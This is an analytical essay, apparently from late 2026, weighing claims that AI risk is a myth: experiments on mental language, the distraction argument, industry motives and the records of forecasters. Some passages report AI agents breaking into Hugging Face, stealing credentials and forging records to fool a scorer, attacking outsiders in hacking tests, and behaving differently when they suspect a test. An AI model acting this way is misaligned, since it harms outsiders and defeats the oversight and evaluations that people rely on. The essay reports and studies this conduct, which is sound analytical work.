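In a random sample of sentences, the average score was −3.28, so a nonhuman pronoun was typically about 27 times as likely as a human one. The score measures how people write about a system, and a writer can use human terms to deny that it is human. For example, one of the high-scoring sentences that Cheng and colleagues print says that language models "don't actually think".

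In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether words change what readers believe in two experiments that varied the term for a system and kept everything else the same. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". People saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as more complex than a computer or an automated system. But when they compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference.

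In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or a system made a decision about a worker called Chris. The decision was either which machine part he should check or how well he had handled customers' calls. Overall, people trusted the system more, and thought its decision fairer, when the story called it an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it said "artificial intelligence". So the most humanlike term made people more wary, whereas critics of such language usually fear the opposite. But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for the system when it judged Chris's calls, and the worst when it assigned his work.

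*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust AI products more when the descriptions use humanlike terms. One of the four researchers was Emily Bender, a leading critic of mental language about AI. The researchers distinguished words that present a machine as a thinker ("knows"), an agent ("chooses"), a living thing ("neurons") or a speaker ("tells"). They invented 16 products, such as a skin scanner and a language tutor, and described each with and without such words. When 954 people chose between pairs of products, they did not trust the ones with humanlike descriptions more overall.

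The first of the two studies found one partial exception. Among people who picked a product presented as a thinker, 54 to 64 percent had seen the humanlike version, where 50 percent would mean no effect. This fits a correlation that Freire and colleagues cite, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. If mental words do harm, words about thinking, such as "knows", may do more of it than words about emotion, such as "feels".

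The newest and most direct test for the debate about risk is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Only half the packets used mental words. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The surveys covered who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society.

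The wording had little or no effect on any of this. Another 97 of the participants read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially. They also used more humanlike language about AI afterwards. So reading can change people's minds within an hour, apparently through a text's claims rather than its wording.

The experiment was large enough to take seriously, with 366 readers of the humanlike versions and 352 readers of the others. Groups of that size would normally give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would put about 58 percent of one group above the other group's average. Hou and colleagues point out that smaller effects could still matter if people meet such language every day for years. The readers had also heard about "artificial intelligence" long before they took part, so none of them started from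 neutral language. McDermott's complaint was about researchers, whom these experiments did not test.

### The same agent in different words

The best defence of describing machines in mental terms comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who wants to predict a chess program's next move could trace the currents through its chips, which is hopeless, or read its code, which is slow. Or they could assume that it knows the rules and wants to protect its queen, which is quick and usually right. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He thought people are justified in using it whenever it predicts behaviour well, and using it doesn't require claiming that the program is conscious.

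The stance has to earn its place. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what gravity already predicts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a harder case, and it helps to describe one of them in several ways:

| Description | What it lets a reader predict | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted to pass, believed that a scorer would read its transcript, and tried to fool the scorer. | If one method is blocked, it will try another. If it learns that no scorer exists, it will stop forging records. | A reader may also expect pride, spite or a fear of being switched off. |
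| A program sent a growing transcript to a fixed network and ran the commands that came back. Training had made steps that led to high scores more likely. | If someone stops the program, everything stops. A message from another agent can change what happens next. | Nobody can work out the next command this way without running the network. |
| OpenAI turned off safeguards, left a route to the internet and did not keep watch. | The same thing could happen wherever a company does this again. | It doesn't explain why some models break out more often than others. |

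Describing the agents as minds explains why they spent days attacking other computers to deceive a scorer that did not exist, when they could have passed with the flags they found on the first night. This behavior is easy to understand as the result of a false belief but very hard to see in a list of calculations. But the same description encourages wrong guesses, such as that the agents wanted to hide their actions from people or keep themselves running. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs.

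The third description is close to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) prefers her description to the widespread reports that the AI had "gone rogue". Mitchell's description is the most useful for a security manager, but it is incomplete, because in the British test Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders far more often than the other models, which also had internet access.

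Ball, a science writer, also worries that mental words take the blame off companies. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noted that the report on the break-in called agents "coordinators" and "recruiters" but assigned no comparable role to the corporation. The complaint is fair, but Ball also objects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of agents as if they were a natural phenomenon like a virus, which has no mind. Writers can omit the company's role with or without mental words, and they can describe that role while still using the word "goal".

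The evidence on blame is mixed. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which whether AI was called an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its makers, while Hou and colleagues found no substantial effect. Hou and colleagues changed only the background reading, so changing the description of the harmful event itself might have a larger effect.

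Avoiding all mental words can lead to mistakes too. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to humanlike traits in other animals. Someone who knows only that a model "predicts the next word" wouldn't expect it to plan a rhyme before starting the line, and someone who thinks of it as a library catalogue wouldn't expect it to create fake accounts. Freire and colleagues, who mostly want models described in less human terms, accept that comparisons with libraries can mislead, because models also transform information and combine it in new ways.

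People may follow bad medical advice if they overestimate a chatbot's understanding, or leave an agent unsupervised with internet access because they underestimate it. It therefore seems better to name the particular ability and give the evidence for it than to ban a list of verbs. For example, "the agent tried four other methods after the first one failed" is about as informative as "the agent was determined" and is easier to verify.

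### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Ball made the same complaint in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. He wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes, AI-made child abuse images and violations of artists' copyright. He also cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's warning that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen for such harms, whether or not anyone intends it.

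Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems in their legislation.
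2. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The researchers find little support for the first step. Investment in AI did grow along with talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Technology executives were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, usually play down the dangers of their products. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a side in this dispute.

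Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention to current harms has held steady or grown. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those harms might have received even more attention without the extinction story. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a month about biased algorithms before that story spread and 120 afterwards. If they would have published 150 without it, the story reduced coverage by 30 articles a month even though the total went up. The evidence also predates the autumn of 2026, when extinction got far more coverage.

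The second step is also doubtful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. Some measures would help with both. For example, requiring companies to monitor their AI agents would be useful against fraud and a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues admit that other measures would compete, since removing prejudice from training data, for instance, might do little about existential risk.

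Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants either read nothing or read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. In the first experiment, they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. In the third, they rated all three.

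Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

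One result does hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The hint of distraction is therefore probably a fluke, although the researchers call the findings on impact mixed.

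In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice to the public, but an experiment like this can't show what happens to laws and budgets. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee with 20 days of hearings can't give each danger 15 days, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars twice. Editors and legislators may also respond to a front-page story very differently from someone who has just read five headlines. To find out whether the extinction story distracts these institutions, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and newspaper space with what they would probably have been without it.

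The danger could be real even if talking about it were proven to be a distraction. A fire alarm distracts people from their work, and whether that is bad depends on whether there is a fire. Critics like Ball think the danger isn't real, and their argument about priorities relies on that belief.

### Does the story serve the companies?

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" both help to sell it. Boosters promise paradise and doomers predict extinction, but both present AI as inevitable and immensely powerful. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for the British magazine Prospect, that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else's understanding. On this view, warnings about AI's danger also flatter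 the people who make it, because only a genius could build something so dangerous.

Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, and that the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the cruder explanations of why AI companies warn about danger. Some people say the companies want to advertise their products, some that they want to distract from nearer harms, and most that they want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Alexander calls all of these "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

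His main evidence for the first point is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. In an earlier survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome such as extinction. The surveys may have worded the question differently, so the increase is less certain than the overall level of concern.

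This is strong evidence that the worry exists outside the companies, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Ball complains that Hubinger's number seems "plucked out of thin air", and a thousand survey answers could be guesses too. Researchers who worry may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Marcus's objection that technical skill doesn't make the companies' staff experts on how the world works applies to academics too.

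Alexander also points to Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak more freely. The resignation is better evidence of his independence, because he no longer had the company's interests to protect. The third godfather, LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Dismissing opinions because of a financial interest would mean dismissing his reassurance as well as Anthropic's warnings.

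Alexander supports the second point with documents. Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. The fear dates back at least to 1965, when Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines and there was hardly an AI industry to benefit from it.

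This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product. But a sincere belief can still spread because it is good for business. Suppose 20 people try to start AI companies, ten of them worried about extinction and ten not. Investors like founders who believe that AI will be immensely powerful, so they fund eight of the worried ones and four of the others. Two thirds of the industry's leaders will then be worried, and none of them has lied. This is the most plausible form of Ball's argument. If it is right, the number of worried chief executives is weak evidence about the danger, but the argument doesn't explain why so many academics are worried too.

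The claim that a plot would be stupid also has some support. Swoboda and colleagues say that frightening people on purpose is a risky strategy for a company, because frightened politicians are likely to regulate the company more. But regulation can still favour large companies. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.1% of its revenue, while a small competitor would have to close.

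The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell more illegal liquor. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to check how the law was written, but they were not evidence about whether drink was harmful. Similarly, a company may ask for a self-serving rule against a real danger.

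A speaker's motive affects how much anyone should learn from a claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and a company then warns about it. If the company was 90 percent likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If it was 90 percent likely to warn about a real danger and 60 percent likely to warn about an imaginary one, the estimate should rise to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. So people who distrust the companies should give their warnings little weight, rather than treat them as signs that the danger is imaginary, and look at other evidence, such as tests by outsiders.

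Amodei has conceded part of the criticism. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", a comparison that Lanier had made years earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible commentators became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence didn't justify. He also accepts that his own concerns could turn out to be moot, for example if AI advances more slowly than he expects. The concession is convenient for him, since some of the people he is criticising would have shut down his company. But in the same passage he says that the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023.

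Dario Amodei's own language also has this problem. He calls the AI he worries about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests citizens with loyalties and ambitions of their own. His more sober definition describes a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on a task, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Researchers can test a system for each of these abilities, but those tests would not show whether it has loyalties or ambitions.

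## What evidence would settle the question

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of whether it will turn on people, and many capability forecasts have now reached their target dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts on these threats, and the others were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years.

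Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Language models also scored higher than both groups expected on three benchmarks. The superforecasters had given the models' scores a 9.3 percent chance in competition mathematics, 7.2 percent on exam questions and 20.1 percent in reading, while the experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent.

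The experts may have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect fast change in their own field. They also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than simply assuming nothing would change.

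More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Developments the company heads expected in six months usually took between six and 18. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the result supports his own view, but he also reports his own misses. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

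AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7, though the forecast for a set of hacking tasks was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, which Narayanan and Kapoor's view would predict.

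The best-known skeptics have a poor record on language models. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts to GPT-2 in 2019. In 2023, when chatbots still couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander chose these quotations to embarrass him, but Pinker does seem to have been wrong about the direction of progress. Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. But he was partly right about the remedy. He argued that neural networks would need to work with symbolic programs, and a language model that writes proofs for Lean to check is roughly that combination.

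Proponents have also predicted dates that proved wrong. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits the mistake. AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

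Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, has done much better. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. He foresaw that models would get better results by writing out intermediate steps, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. He also expected AI propaganda to work better than it has.

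The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025, the median forecasts of three of its authors for an AI that can do nearly everything people can were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

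*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters' review of their own predictions, puts real progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. They say they misjudged how much AI would be helping with research by now and were wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects, which it apparently has not done. Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but it makes the forecast hard to refute until the predicted date is close.

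Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will automate coding should be testable soon. He estimates that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast as they would be without it, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain over working without AI would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19. He estimates that this gain doubles every five months, so the growth would take about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If AI companies still need large teams of programmers in 2031, he will have been clearly wrong.

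### How far one result should move a reader

A failed forecast should reduce confidence in the view behind it by an amount that depends on what the rival view predicted. Suppose one view implied a 2.3 percent chance of the Olympiad medal and another implied 50 percent. The medal shifts the odds toward the second view by a factor of 50/2.3, or about 22. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour the second by about 22 to 1, while someone who had thought the first ten times as likely should favour the second by about 2 to 1.

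The 50 percent is invented, and with the experts' real figure of 8.6 percent, the shift is only 3.7. Combining the medal with the three benchmarks would give a shift of about 65 towards the experts if the four results were independent. They weren't, because all four depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so a shift of 65 would come from counting much the same surprise several times.

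These odds compare views about ability. Someone who expects superintelligence to take over and someone who expects it to be helpful both expect rapid progress, so both might have given the medal a 50 percent chance. The odds between their views are then multiplied by 50/50, or 1, so they don't change. The medal is therefore evidence against the view that AI couldn't do mathematics, but it is almost no evidence about whether Pinker is right that machines won't seek power.

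In the institute's data, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Progress since then hasn't brought the estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's figure of 25 percent for extinction within a few decades with experts' estimates of 0.3 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

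### Looking for shared tests

In April and May 2023, the institute asked people on both sides to find events that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 people who were concerned about AI. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it might exclude a world in which many people survived under an AI's control.

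By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public, and one had come to think that AI was more likely to take over without killing everyone.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for events that might narrow the gap. For the most promising, participants estimated the chance of the event by 2030 and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't. These are the group medians for five of the events:

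| Event by 2030 | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| Researchers find a solution to alignment | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2% | 24% |
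| Major powers go to war | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 19% |

The first event has happened. The skeptics had given it a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent, so the concerned group was further off. By their own figures, neither group should change its view of the danger much. The result might have mattered more if they had disagreed about whether very capable AI was coming, but the skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

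The second event was among the best they found for reducing the groups' disagreement, but on average it would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gained resources, including other people's credentials. But something external probably ended most of the leading agents' runs, so the attack is poor evidence that AI can avoid shutdown.

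Arithmetic explains some of the stubbornness. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic at 0.1 percent therefore can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, because a tenth of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Even open-minded people with very low estimates will usually expect those estimates to stay low.

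The groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so these figures don't represent skeptics or proponents in general.

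A second attempt brought together people who had written opposing forecasts. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) describe a two-day workshop where several of them looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so more high scores won't show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores reveal little about performance in real jobs, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A test that separates the two views would therefore have to measure how well AI does whole jobs over months.

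Their shared forecasts can also be wrong. They all expected AI to still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the model that found the counterexample in the invariant subspace problem did something very like this in 2026. They also said they wouldn't be surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris in 2029, which looks like a safer forecast.

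### Tests for the five claims

"AI risk is a myth" can mean any of five claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | What would count against it | What would count for it | Where this stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems don't think or understand | Models apply what they learned in one task to a very different one without help | Their skill keeps collapsing when testers change the setting but not the problem | Mixed. Models build internal maps of what their data describe, but often need examples before they use them |
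| Their methods can't reach general intelligence | One system does almost any office job to an employer's standard, including unfamiliar jobs | Years of extra computing power bring little progress on work that no program can check | Models have proved famous theorems, but none of six met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff |
| Very capable AI would have no goals that set it against people | More capable agents keep breaking rules in ordinary work, and find new ways when developers stop the old ones | Rule-breaking almost disappears in capable agents that can't tell whether they are in a test | Agents have attacked outsiders during hacking tests. Newer Claude models did so less in replays, but more often said they were being tested |
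| The danger lies in people and devices | Software does great harm that nobody ordered, through ordinary accounts and connections | Serious harm keeps tracing back to human attackers, and limits on access stop the rest | Agents broke into a company against their instructions, but people had left them a way out |
| The story of danger serves someone's interests | Outsiders with nothing to gain see the companies' internal evidence and share the fear | Internal documents show executives doubting their own warnings | Many academics share the fear, and Coxon says executives are more afraid in private |

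The third row matters most to the argument about takeover, and its tests are the hardest to run. To be 95 percent confident that an agent attacks outsiders in fewer than one run in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 runs in a row without an attack. Even then, the true rate could be just under the limit, which would mean nearly 100 attacks in a million runs. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use, and that assumption isn't safe if the agents often suspect they are being tested.

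The fourth row could easily lead to an argument about blame instead of an answer, because somebody always built the software and gave it access. It would help to ask whether sensible limits on access would have stopped the harm while leaving the agent useful. If so, Lanier's advice about actuators is enough for that kind of agent.

### What no test could settle

Even perfect results on the first row would leave part of the claim open. If a machine did everything a thinker does, people could still disagree about whether it was thinking, because they would disagree about what the word means. spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), by Norman Lewis, says the most advanced models can't think or reason "as humans do". With that qualifier, the claim is probably true, since models and brains work differently in many ways, and no theorem a model proves could count against it. But the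 qualified claim gives no reason to expect the models to fail at anything. The same is true of Noë's claim that nothing matters to a computer.

The probability of extinction is almost as hard to test. The skeptics in the 2023 study put the chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe at 99.88 percent, and the concerned group put it at 80 percent. That outcome would therefore multiply the odds in the skeptics' favor by only about 1.25 (99.88/80). A catastrophe would multiply the odds in the concerned group's favor by about 167 (20/0.12), but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

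Earlier evidence could also arrive too late. Most of the questions in the 2023 study have a 2030 deadline, but Kokotajlo estimates that an automated coder will arrive in 2028. The only way to fully test whether people can control a system much more capable than themselves is to build one.

For a while, only AI companies may have some of the most useful evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether a self-improvement loop will start within two to ten years. The companies would be the first to see such a loop. In their joint statement, both sides say that rapid, secret progress is dangerous and that the public should learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study show the difficulty of making such information public.

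### What each side says would change its mind

The skeptics in the 2023 study mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. They said they would become more worried if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, or if it deliberately swung a democratic election. The same would be true if developers tried to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it had sought power. OpenAI has deactivated the main model from the Hugging Face attack. Whether this meets the last condition depends on why the company did so and on whether stealing credentials to fool a scorer counts as seeking power.

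Narayanan and Kapoor have been unusually clear about what would count against their view of AI as a normal technology. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI comes into use within a decade of their statement, and they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research should therefore worry them somewhat, though they expect slow feedback from the real world to limit what self-improvement can do.

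In 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate any published proof into a form that a computer can check. The last looks much closer now that Claude writes enormous proofs in Lean. Cooking looks furthest away, judging by the robots' trouble with the dishwasher. If Marcus lost, it would show that he was wrong about general intelligence. But he already presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, and none of the five tasks bears on his doubt that it could kill everyone.

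Among proponents, the concerned group in the 2023 study would have lowered its estimate to about 2 percent if researchers solved alignment by 2030. Both groups gave that a 5 percent chance. The concerned group would also have lowered its estimate slightly if years passed without evaluators finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Kokotajlo changes his dates when AI progresses slower or faster than in his scenario, but slower progress only postpones the danger he describes. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the hardest to test, because they largely discount the friendly behaviour of today's models. A method that could read a model's goals from its internal calculations, and correctly predict its behaviour in situations where it had never been tested, would test their argument much more directly.
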